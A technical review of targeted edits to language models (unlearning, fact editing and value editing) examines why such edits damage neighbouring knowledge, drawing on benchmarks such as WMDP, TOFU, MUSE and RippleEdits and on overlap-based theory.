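# Limiting collateral damage from targeted edits to a language model's knowledge and values

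## What a targeted edit is, and what counts as collateral damage

A targeted edit is a change to a trained language model that should alter one part of its knowledge or behaviour and leave the rest as it was. Developers may want one because a person asks them to remove private data, a publisher objects to copied text, a fact has gone out of date, or the model gives answers that would help someone build a weapon. Training a new model without the offending material would in principle settle many of these cases, but it costs too much to repeat for every request. Developers therefore adjust the existing weights, the billions of numbers the model uses to compute its output. Ordinary training does not put each topic in its own block of weights, so an update that weakens one piece of knowledge usually changes others too. The unwanted changes are collateral damage.

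Researchers have studied dangerous virology more than any other case. A developer wants a chat model to lose knowledge that would help someone make a pandemic pathogen, but still answer ordinary biology questions and refuse other kinds of harmful requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The WMDP Benchmark* on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion weights. Their editing method, RMU, cut the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

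That average barely fell, but some individual subjects lost more. College biology went from 68.1% to 63.2%, and virology from 52.4% to 25.9%, roughly the score expected from guessing. The virology questions in MMLU are introductory, and Li and colleagues count this loss as a fault of the method. Neither exam tests refusals. A LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, reports that a version of Llama-3-8B edited with RMU refused less often than the base model. That is a different model from Zephyr, but a developer who looked only at exam scores would miss a side effect like this.

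### Three kinds of edit

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has or uses specified knowledge or behaviour, as in the Zephyr experiment. A knowledge edit replaces one stored fact with another, such as the name of a company's chief executive. Some related answers should also change as a result. These changes are called ripple effects, and they are not damage. A value edit changes what the model approves, prefers or refuses in a specified class of cases. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse to give laboratory protocols for pathogens while still explaining how vaccines work. Value edits can cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broad harmful behaviour.

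Developers can often reach the same goal with more than one kind of edit. For hazardous biology, a developer can remove the knowledge (unlearning) or leave it in place and train the model to refuse. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) finds that conventional refusal training makes models refuse too much and that unlearning reduces their useful abilities. It also finds that models refuse more precisely when they retain more knowledge of the hazardous domain. If that holds generally, two of the developer's wishes in the virology case conflict, because removing the knowledge also makes the model worse at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones.

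Knowledge and values may need different treatment. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that where a model stores facts stays largely the same through post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), but the internal directions associated with refusal change substantially. A safeguard that works for facts may therefore not work for refusals.

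All three kinds of edit nevertheless share one form. Write $\theta$ for the edited weights and $T$ for the target set, the examples or facts that the edit should change (in unlearning, the forget set). Let $S_1,\dots,S_m$ be sets of inputs outside the target, such as neighbouring facts, general exam questions and harmful requests. The problem is then

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_T(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_i(\theta,\text{ref})\le \kappa_i \quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,m.$$

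Here $L_T$ is small when behaviour on the target has changed as intended, $D_i$ is the unwanted change on $S_i$ relative to some reference, and $\kappa_i$ is how much of that change the developer will tolerate.

Most methods do not solve this problem directly. They minimise a weighted sum, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write as

$$J(\theta)=\lambda_f L_f(\theta)+\lambda_r L_r(\theta)+\gamma\,\Omega(\theta,\theta_0).$$

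The term $L_f$ rewards forgetting, $L_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set (the examples used during the edit to preserve the model's other behaviour), and $\Omega$ penalises distance from the original weights $\theta_0$. The two formulas are not equivalent in practice, because in a weighted sum enough progress on forgetting can offset a good deal of damage, and choosing the weights does not fix in advance how much. The retain term also covers only the examples that somebody thought to include. For Zephyr the retain set was general Wikipedia text, so the loss had no term specifically for preserving introductory virology.

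Xu and colleagues reintroduce the limits at the testing stage. An edit passes only if the target's remaining influence is low enough, useful ability is high enough, and change outside the target is small enough, with all three thresholds declared before the result is judged.

### The methods that recur

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* why this tends to ruin the model. The loss has no upper limit, and an example that the model has already stopped predicting still changes the weights as strongly as before. In their tests, the model's usefulness soon dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

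*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) is their remedy. It minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $r$ compares the probability that the edited model gives to the unwanted answer $y$ with the probability that the original model gave it. Differentiating shows that each example contributes its gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. That multiplier is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely, so examples drop out once the model has forgotten them. As $\beta$ approaches 0 the multiplier stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

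NPO weakens its updates as the model forgets, but it does not protect anything outside the forget set. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used it to remove news articles from a model. Before the edit, the model scored 55.2 on questions about other articles it was supposed to keep. With NPO alone, that score fell to 0. When they added a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on the retain set, it fell only to 45.4, but the model still scored 49.0 on the articles it should have forgotten, down from 63.9.

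*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), the method in the Zephyr case, acts on activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta-h_{\theta_0}\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation at one chosen layer and $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout. On hazardous text the update drives the activation towards a large meaningless vector that later layers cannot use. On retain text it holds the activation at its original value. Li and colleagues found it sufficient to update three layers.

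*Locate-then-edit* methods are the usual choice for single facts. They find a layer the model relies on to recall a fact about a subject, then solve for a small change to one of that layer's weight matrices so that the layer produces the new fact instead. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, which changes a single matrix.

*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) restricts the updates that training can make, and it can be combined with many of the losses above. It freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and trains an addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. Training fewer parameters takes fewer computing resources, but it does not by itself guarantee a smaller change in behaviour.

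### Measures and test sets

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A perplexity of 10 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. KL divergence measures how far one distribution over outputs, $p$, is from another, $q$: $\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. It is zero when the two are equal. It can detect a shift in probabilities even when the most likely answer, and therefore the exam score, stays the same.

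Five test sets appear throughout the literature.

- TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. A model learns all of them and must then forget 2, 10 or 20. Questions about the remaining authors, real authors and world facts check for damage at increasing distance from the target. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning.
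- MUSE uses real text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and scores an edit on six criteria that include privacy and repeated removal requests.
- WMDP, which has 3,668 questions in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, stands in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A successful edit lowers the score.
- MMLU usually serves as the check on general knowledge.
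- CounterFact tests knowledge edits with 21,919 records. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes them, each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement and adds paraphrases, which should follow the edit, and neighbourhood prompts, which should not. After an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, for instance, the Musée d'Orsay should still be in Paris. Specificity is the share of such prompts that the model still gets right.

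### What the damage is measured against

Researchers measure damage by comparing the edited model with a reference, and they use at least three kinds. The first is the original model, which is the easiest to use because the developer already has it. The second is the retrained reference, the model that training without the target data would have produced. The third is a specification, written before the edit, of what should change and what should stay. Li and colleagues wrote something like this when they sorted biology by level of hazard and listed general biology as knowledge to keep.

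The MUSE experiment on the Harry Potter novels shows how far the three can diverge. Lee and colleagues trained one model on the novels and a fan wiki, and a retrained reference on the wiki alone. The original model scored 59.4 on questions about the novels. The retrained reference scored 28.9, presumably because the wiki and general language skill supply some of the answers. But the benchmark's written criterion is that the model should be unable to answer such questions. Gradient ascent brought the score to 0, which meets the written criterion but is 28.9 points below the retrained reference.

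Overshooting is a failure if the aim is privacy, because an attacker can look for text that the model predicts abnormally badly and infer that someone removed it.

The references disagree about damage as well. On questions about the wiki, which the edit was supposed to leave alone, the original model scored 66.9 and the retrained reference 74.5. One editing method, which subtracts from the weights the change that extra training on the novels would cause, ended at 64.7. That is a loss of about 3% against the original model and 13% against the retrained reference. (The same method left the score on the novels at 52.4, so it had not forgotten much either.)

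A reference model retrained without the target data can also do worse on neighbouring topics. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on English Wikipedia with and without its biology articles. The model trained without them was worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, although its training data still included those articles. Part of Zephyr's loss in virology may therefore be a gap that a model never trained on the hazardous papers would also have. We can't tell how much of it is, because there is no retrained Zephyr to compare with.

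For a request to delete someone's data, the retrained reference seems the right standard, because the complaint is about what training on that data did. It fits the removal of dangerous virology less well. If a developer promised users a working knowledge of introductory virology and the edit removes it, the developer has broken that promise, even if retraining would have removed it too. Many edits also have no usable retrained reference because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a fact or capability may come from training records that nobody can identify. Value edits often have the same problem, which leaves the original model and a written specification as the standards for comparison.

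### Five strengths of claim

Papers on editing use words such as "preserves" for claims of very different strength.

An *exact guarantee on listed inputs* means that the edit provably does not change the output on any input in a given list. Suppose an edit adds $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix $W$, and $k$ is an input vector to that layer. If $\Delta W k=0$, then $(W+\Delta W)k=Wk$, so the layer's output for $k$ is unchanged. The guarantee does not cover vectors outside the list, even one produced by a paraphrase of the question that produced $k$.

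A *theorem under assumptions* covers more cases, but only those where its assumptions hold. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. Their proof concerns a simple logistic classifier, so for a large language model it explains the experiments but guarantees nothing about the next edit. Stronger theorems bound the distance between an edited model and the retrained reference, but their algorithms need the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is infeasible to compute for a model with billions of weights.

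A *statistical bound on a sampled population* comes from random sampling. If a developer draws 300 prompts at random from a month of real traffic and finds that the edit changed none of the answers, they can be 95% confident that it would change the answers to fewer than 1% of the prompts in that traffic. The bound does not extend to other traffic, and the changes it allows for could include a rare but serious failure. Some statistical tests don't yield a bound. Maini and colleagues test whether an unlearned model's answers on the forget set are distinguishable from those of a retrained model, but if the test finds no difference, that may only mean that the sample was small.

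A *prediction made before the edit* estimates the damage from the data alone. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) ran unlearning on 100 forget sets and fitted models that predict how much of the damage reaches another set of texts, using features such as the two sets' similarity in meaning and vocabulary. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, their best model explained 82% of the variation on topics left out of its fitting, and the best figure on a further held-out topic was 71%. This is accurate enough to flag risky edits, but fitting the models first requires running many edits with the same algorithm.

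A *measurement after the edit* is the most common kind of claim and includes all the exam scores above. It holds for the prompts tested, and the result depends on the measure used. Su and colleagues checked the same edited models in two ways. Perplexity on unrelated topics had risen to 2.3 times its value before the edit, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those topics had fallen by only 2.9 percentage points.

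These five do not form a strict ranking, because a developer may find a careful measurement on fifty thousand prompts more useful than an exact guarantee on fifty.

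## Why an edit changes neighbouring knowledge

When Li and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr, the model's score in introductory virology halved, while its exam average barely changed. Damage is often concentrated near the target like this, and a linear model is enough to explain why.

### Overlap in a linear model

Suppose a model represents each example as a vector $x$ and predicts the number $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ is its list of weights. Let $x_f$ be the example to forget, $y_f$ its recorded answer and $r=\theta\cdot x_f-y_f$ the model's error on it. If the loss is squared error, one step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ adds $2\eta r\,x_f$ to the weights. The prediction on any other example $x_q$ then changes by

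$$2\eta r\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, or overlap, of the two vectors. The prediction on the target itself changes by $2\eta r\lVert x_f\rVert^2$. If all vectors have length 1, the ratio of the two changes is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.9 therefore moves nine-tenths as far as the target, whatever the step size, and the same is true of ordinary training in the other direction. Only examples at right angles to the target stay where they were. The meaning of the examples matters only through their vectors, so two facts that a person would call unrelated disturb each other if the model happens to represent them alike.

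Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, turn this into a statement about loss. They run $T$ steps of gradient ascent on one deleted example and compare the result with the retrained reference. Each step multiplies the error on the deleted example by $1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$, and every other example picks up a share of that growing error in proportion to its overlap. On a retained example, the expected squared loss ends up higher than the retrained model's by

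$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\left(\frac{(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T-1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\right)^2\sigma^2+O_p(1/n).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the recorded answers, and the last term shrinks as the number of training examples $n$ grows. The overlap is squared because the loss squares the errors, so cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give excess losses in the ratio 81 to 25 to 1.

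The table shows the excess loss when $2\eta=0.1$ and the vectors have length 1. Losses are in multiples of $\sigma^2$, which is roughly the retrained model's loss on such an example.

| Cosine with the target | Excess after 10 steps | Excess after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 26.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 8.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Running an edit for ten more steps multiplies the damage by thirteen but does not change how it is distributed, so stopping early limits the amount of damage without changing where it occurs.

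These figures are averages over the noise. In a single run, a neighbour may have an error of the opposite sign, which the edit reduces. The proof also assumes normally distributed data and more examples than dimensions. Under those conditions, deleting one example hardly changes the retrained model, so measuring damage against the original model gives almost the same result as measuring it against the retrained one.

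### Why training on the retain set leaves gaps

Instead of using gradient ascent, a developer can make a classifier forget by continuing to train it on the forget set with labels drawn at random at every step. Dolgova and Stich analyse this method for logistic regression, where a fixed S-shaped curve turns the number $\theta\cdot x$, called the logit, into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50% and 3 means 95%. They assume at least as many dimensions as training examples, so that the model can fit every example exactly.

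Apart from weight decay (a routine pull of all weights towards zero), every random-label update is a weighted sum of the forget set's vectors, so a retained example's logit changes only through its projection onto their span. With a single forgotten example and vectors of length 1, the projection is again the cosine. If the edit lowers the target's logit from 4 to 0, a retained neighbour that started at 95% ends at 35% with a cosine of 0.9, at 73% with 0.5 and at 93% with 0.1. If the developer runs the process to convergence with weight decay on, every logit drifts to 0 and the model gives a probability of 50% on every question, instead of approaching the retrained model.

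The natural response is to also train on retained data during the edit. Dolgova and Stich prove that if the developer uses the whole retain set and vanishingly small weight decay, the edited model agrees with the retrained model on every retained example, though the two may differ on anything else.

A two-dimensional case shows how this happens. Let the only retained example be $x_r=(1,0)$, with a logit of 3, and let the example to forget be $x_f=(0.8,0.6)$. Retraining on $x_r$ alone gives the weights $(3,0)$, the smallest that fit. The retrained model assigns $x_f$ a logit of 2.4 because it resembles $x_r$. In the edited model, random labels pull the logit of $x_f$ to 0 on average, while the logit of $x_r$ stays at 3. Only the weights $(3,-4)$ produce both logits.

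For an unseen query halfway between the two examples, the retrained model gives a probability of 94% and the edited model gives 82%. For a query nine-tenths of the way towards $x_f$, the probabilities are 92% and 57%. The edited model is exactly right on $x_r$ itself, so a check on the retain set would find no damage. The retained data fix the weights only in the directions they occupy, and the random labels determine the weights in the other directions.

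A low loss on the retain set is therefore weak evidence that the edit preserved neighbouring knowledge outside that set. Developers have to test for this with neighbours that were not used to train the edit.

### Soft targets from a local teacher

The harm in this example comes from setting the target logit on $x_f$ to 0 when a retrained model would give 2.4. Dolgova and Stich call this target mismatch. With a target of 2.4, the edit would have produced the weights $(3,0)$ and harmed performance on no query. A developer who had the retrained model could read the right targets from it, but would not need the edit.

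Their substitute is a small teacher model trained only on the retained examples closest to the forget set. The teacher's probabilities on the forgotten examples become soft targets, which spread probability over several classes instead of assigning one label. The main model then trains on these targets and the retain set's ordinary labels. In the two-dimensional case, a teacher trained on $x_r$ alone gives exactly 2.4. More generally, when a single retained example is used as support, the bound on the remaining error shrinks as that example's cosine similarity with the forgotten example approaches 1.

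They tested the method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by deleting half the training images of couches. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Couches in the test set | Deleted couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 68.6 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 73.2 |
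| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 53.4 |

Gradient ascent lowered the score by 1.3 points across all the retained images, but by 33 points on the retained couches. It also caused less forgetting than retraining did. The local teacher came much closer to retraining on both measures and took about a seventh as long as retraining.

How well the remedy works depends on what the teacher learns from. A teacher trained on random or distant images classified almost none of the deleted couches correctly, and the edited model then forgot too much. A teacher trained on the nearest thousand images got 47.9% right. A teacher that used the original model's internal features classified 98.5% of the deleted images correctly, because those features already encoded them, so the edit removed nothing. This could be a problem for language models, where the obvious low-compute teacher is one built on the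 model to be edited.

The method also does not always protect the neighbours well. When the researchers deleted 90% of the couches, accuracy on the rest was 75.6%, compared with 98.8% for retraining.

Soft targets also use the retrained model as the standard, which suits privacy requests better than the removal of dangerous virology. The retrained classifier still recognises nearly half of the deleted couches from its knowledge of the others, and the teacher's targets are meant to produce the same result. A developer who wants the model to know less than that must deliberately depart from the standard, and may have to accept some damage to nearby knowledge.

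### Does the same rule hold in a language model?

Dolgova and Stich's proofs cover linear and logistic regression, and their experiments use image classifiers. A language model differs in that training changes the representations themselves. For a single small step, though, a formula of the same shape applies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) takes it from Ren and Sutherland: when a network trains on an example $x$ with answer $y$, its log-probabilities on another input $x'$ change by

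$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal A(x')\,\mathcal K(x',x)\,\mathcal G(x,y).$$

$\mathcal G$ gives the direction and strength of the push on the outputs for $x$. The kernel $\mathcal K$ measures how much changing the weights to alter the output on $x$ also alters the output on $x'$. $\mathcal A$ converts the result into log-probabilities. In a linear model, $\mathcal K$ is the inner product of the two input vectors.

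However, $\mathcal K$ can change during training. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) notes that it stays almost constant in very wide networks with very small learning rates, but not in general. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds it relatively stable throughout training in an experiment on handwritten digits. So the overlap before an edit should predict the edit's side effects fairly well if the edit is short and changes the weights only slightly, but less well if it is long or changes them a lot.

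Several studies of language models find the predicted pattern. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should LLMs Forget* that damage to retained examples is local, and their method samples the vulnerable neighbours more often. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), which covers images and safety-related text, also treats the retained examples most correlated with the forget set as the most exposed, and repairs them in a second stage.

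In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) measured how unlearning a set of facts affected the facts the model was meant to retain. Afterwards, the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones (average cosine similarity 0.61) had an answer probability of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the least similar quarter (average cosine similarity 0.48). They don't give either quarter's probability before the edit, so part of the gap may have been there already.

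They also prove that any update which moves the target's representation must move every representation within a certain distance of it. This sets a minimum drift for close neighbours. It doesn't establish a limit on the drift of distant facts, although Dahal and colleagues treat it as if it does.

All of this evidence is correlational. Facts close to the target might also be rarer or harder, and so easier to lose. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, come closer to a causal test by changing the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. The models differed in how many training steps, from none to all, used the method of Shilov and colleagues, which lets biology articles update only a small set of reserved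 weights. The more steps used the method, the further apart the models' representations of biology and other subjects were. The researchers then unlearned biology from every model with three standard methods, none of which used information about the reserved weights.

At the same level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the models with the best-separated biology. This held for RMU and for a variant of gradient ascent. With the third method, which fine-tunes on retained text while pushing the weights away from their starting point, the most entangled model lost only 1.3 times as much, and the error bars overlapped. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, the gradient-ascent variant again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model, while RMU showed no clear order.

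Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training could have changed something besides the overlap. Their result is still the best evidence so far that shared representations cause the damage and don't merely accompany it. It also suggests that limiting the damage depends partly on whoever trains the model, because a developer who receives a finished model can't easily separate its subjects.

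### How far the damage reaches in practice

Su and colleagues measured the spread across many edits. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics by similarity of meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, a method that trains the model to imitate an adjusted version of its own outputs. After each edit, they measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages from the same topic and on the other nine topics.

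In all six combinations of model and method, average damage was greatest on the target, smaller on the same topic and smallest on distant topics. The amount of damage depended heavily on the method. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the target to between 1.05 and 1.65 times its starting value, while gradient ascent on Qwen raised it to 12.85 times that value.

For gradient ascent on Llama, the researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages:

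| Text | Perplexity, as a multiple of its value before the edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Distant topics | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

(The perplexity figures reported alongside the accuracy test are slightly lower, at 4.97, 3.49 and 2.31.)

The accuracy figures fit the overlap account less well than the perplexities do. Accuracy fell almost as much on questions about distant topics as on questions about the same topic. One likely reason is that any two English passages overlap somewhat because both rely on the model's general command of the language, which gradient ascent with no retain term also damages. A developer who checks only the close neighbours of a target would miss the damage to distant topics.

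To compare edits of different strength, Su and colleagues define a damage ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\text{perplexity on other text, after}/\text{before})}{\log(\text{perplexity on the forget set, after}/\text{before})}.$$

A ratio of 0 means that the edit did not harm the other text, 1 means that it harmed that text as much as the target, and a ratio above 1 means that it harmed that text more. The averages for gradient ascent on Llama give ratios of about 0.81 for text on the same topic and 0.54 for text on distant topics with no connection to the target. The ratio is a rough empirical counterpart of the overlap in the linear model, where the neighbour's change divided by the target's change equalled the cosine.

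Their models predict the damage ratio before an edit from 80 features, such as passage length, vocabulary and distances between sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a passage's meaning). A separate small model produced the embeddings. The strongest single feature was the distance between the average embedding of the forget set and that of the other text, and a greater distance predicted less damage.

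For gradient ascent on Llama, the predictor that explained 82% of the variation on left-out topics explained only 57% on the topic held back entirely, where a different predictor did best, at 71%. The results for Qwen were similar. The predictor that did best on the left-out topics explained 87% of the variation there but only 50% on the topic held back entirely, where a simpler linear predictor explained 75%. A developer can't know in advance which predictor will do best on a new topic, so 57% and 50% are the more realistic figures.

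The distance between averages leaves out some information that helps predict damage. In a check on Llama under gradient ascent, predictions from those averages alone had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the actual damage, compared with 0.54 for the full set of features. The absolute values of these correlations may be unreliable, because the paper reports 0.59 for UNDIAL in this check and 0.86 to 0.90 for what appears to be the same test elsewhere. The comparison between the two sets of features is still useful.

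Three bands give only a coarse measure of distance. *RippleBench* (2025) generates questions at graded distances from any chosen concept, so a tester can plot damage against distance as a curve. It includes a version built from the biology part of WMDP. The paper uses "ripple effect" for any spread of an edit through the model's knowledge, including unwanted spread.

### A minimum price for erasing a direction

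The damage from gradient ascent depends on how long the edit runs. *SCOPE* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of edit for which geometry alone sets a minimum amount of damage, in classifiers of images and of speakers' voices. The last layer of such a classifier scores each class by the inner product of a feature vector $z$ with that class's weight vector. A developer can delete several classes by removing certain directions from $z$ on every input. *SCOPE* counts the classes as deleted when no linear classifier trained on the edited features can tell them apart, which requires removing every direction in which their average features differ.

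The trouble is that the retained classes use some of the same directions. Define the retain cost as the average squared change in the retained classes' scores, added up over those classes. Cai and colleagues prove that the lowest cost any such deletion can achieve is

$$\sum_i\cos^2\theta_i\,\rho_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the directions to be deleted and the directions that the retained classes use, and $\rho_i$ (unrelated to the damage ratio) is how strongly the retained scores depend on the $i$-th of these. With one direction on each side and the same $\rho$, cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 again give costs in the ratio 81 to 25 to 1. The cost is zero only at right angles. They call this minimum the entanglement frontier, and it binds every fixed linear map that deletes the classes.

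The theorem assumes that each class's features follow a normal distribution with the same covariance. The version above also assumes that the retained features spread equally in all directions, though a more general version drops this. The theorem does not apply to deleting a single class, since there is then no second deleted class to confuse it with. Within those limits, the formula accounted for between 93% and 100% of the variation in measured damage across five datasets and two types of network. Removing the same number of random directions did far less damage, so the overlap explains the damage better than the amount removed does.

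The minimum applies because a fixed map treats all inputs alike. SCOPE avoids it with a gate, a number $g(z)$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the erasure each input receives:

$$M(z)=z-g(z)\,Pz,$$

where $P$ picks out the directions to erase. The gate compares the highest score among the deleted classes with the highest among the retained ones. It is close to 1 when a deleted class leads clearly and close to 0 when a retained class does. Most retained inputs therefore pass through nearly untouched. Cai and colleagues prove that the retain cost is at most $\sqrt{\alpha}\,\kappa$, where $\alpha$ is the gate's average value on retained inputs and $\kappa$ is a constant that does not depend on the gate. Because of the square root, even a gate that averages only 1% on retained inputs has a bound of a tenth of $\kappa$. The measured costs were at most half of what the bound allows.

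The researchers isolated the gate's effect by deleting ten speakers from a voice classifier with and without it. A fresh linear classifier trained on the edited features recognised the retained speakers 80.9% of the time without the gate and 92.4% with it. It recognised none of the deleted speakers in either case. This is a stricter standard of deletion than retraining meets. When the researchers retrained a model without twenty of the speakers, a linear classifier could still use its features to tell those twenty apart 98% of the time.

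The gate doesn't fully protect neighbouring knowledge. An input that scores equally for a deleted and a retained class gets half of the erasure, so any remaining damage should fall on the retained inputs that most resemble the target. The original network also stays intact behind the gate, so anyone with the weights can remove the gate, which makes the method a poor fit for downloadable models.

Cai and colleagues did not test SCOPE on language models, which have no short list of classes whose scores a gate could compare. But they cite earlier language-model systems that withhold an answer when they detect a question about the forgotten material. These systems depend on their detector in the same way. If it misses a paraphrase, the system gives the answer it should have withheld, and if it flags a harmless question about a related topic, the system withholds an answer that the model still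 has.

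## Which related facts should change after an edit

When an edit replaces a fact, other facts that depend on it should change too. If a developer edits a model to change a person's birthplace from Paris to Tokyo, the country of birth should change from France to Japan, but the person's profession should stay the same. If the edit changed only the birthplace, the model's answers would place the birth in both Tokyo and France.

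Researchers use "ripple effect" in opposite senses. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the updates that logically follow from an edit, such as a new country of birth when a person's birthplace is edited. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a side effect that editing methods should remove completely. Its repair method searches a database for the facts that changed most after the edit and retrains the model on them. The published selection rule does not exempt facts that the edit implies, so the repair could undo a correct update if the database still lists the old country of birth.

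### One edit and six tests

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for both required and forbidden changes. It represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. One example edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Correct answer after the edit | Does the edit require a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince, because the relation is symmetric | Yes |
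| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Yes |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling | Yes |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | No |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person as before | No |

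Both compositionality tests require two steps of reasoning. In Compositionality I, the model starts from Prince and follows the new link to a fact about Carminowe. In Compositionality II, it starts from the record label and must identify Prince before it can use the new link.

Cohen and colleagues generated the questions from Wikidata, a public database, using hand-written rules for 54 relations. For each relation, the rules list the others that depend on it. A change of mother, for example, can change someone's siblings, aunts and uncles. The facts that should stay the same come from relations outside that list. The questions go no further than two steps from the edit, so they would not detect whether editing the capital of France had changed the model's answer about the population of Poland.

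### Scores on RippleEdits

The benchmark's three subsets contain 4,000 edits: 2,000 facts recently added or changed in Wikidata, 1,000 false changes to randomly chosen facts and 1,000 false changes to facts about popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 questions on average. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested five models, from GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They edited weights with ROME; MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts; and MEND, in which a second network turns gradients into local edits. Average accuracy for these methods ranged from 38% to 66%.

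In-context editing, a simpler method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", did better. On LLaMA-7B it beat ROME by 29 points on average. For popular subjects on that model, ROME scored 22.0% on logical generalization and 20.6% on relation specificity, while in-context editing scored 57.2% and 78.0%. ROME therefore missed most of the required changes and disturbed most of the facts about the same subject that the model had previously answered correctly.

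When ROME failed on LLaMA, the model gave its old answer in 20.5% of the sampled cases. In 45% it declined to answer, and in the rest it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. The edits had usually changed the model's response about the related fact, but not to the right answer.

These models are old, but the same weakness appears in newer tests. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) made 120 edits to LLaMA-2-7B's knowledge of popular subjects. The table shows accuracy as a percentage. IKE puts worked examples in the prompt, and MEGA, their own method, changes activations while the model runs.

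| Method | Edited fact | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99 | 20 | 4 | 73 | 53 |
| MEMIT | 98 | 18 | 3 | 79 | 41 |
| IKE | 93 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 86 |
| MEGA | 82 | 7 | 25 | 64 | 33 |

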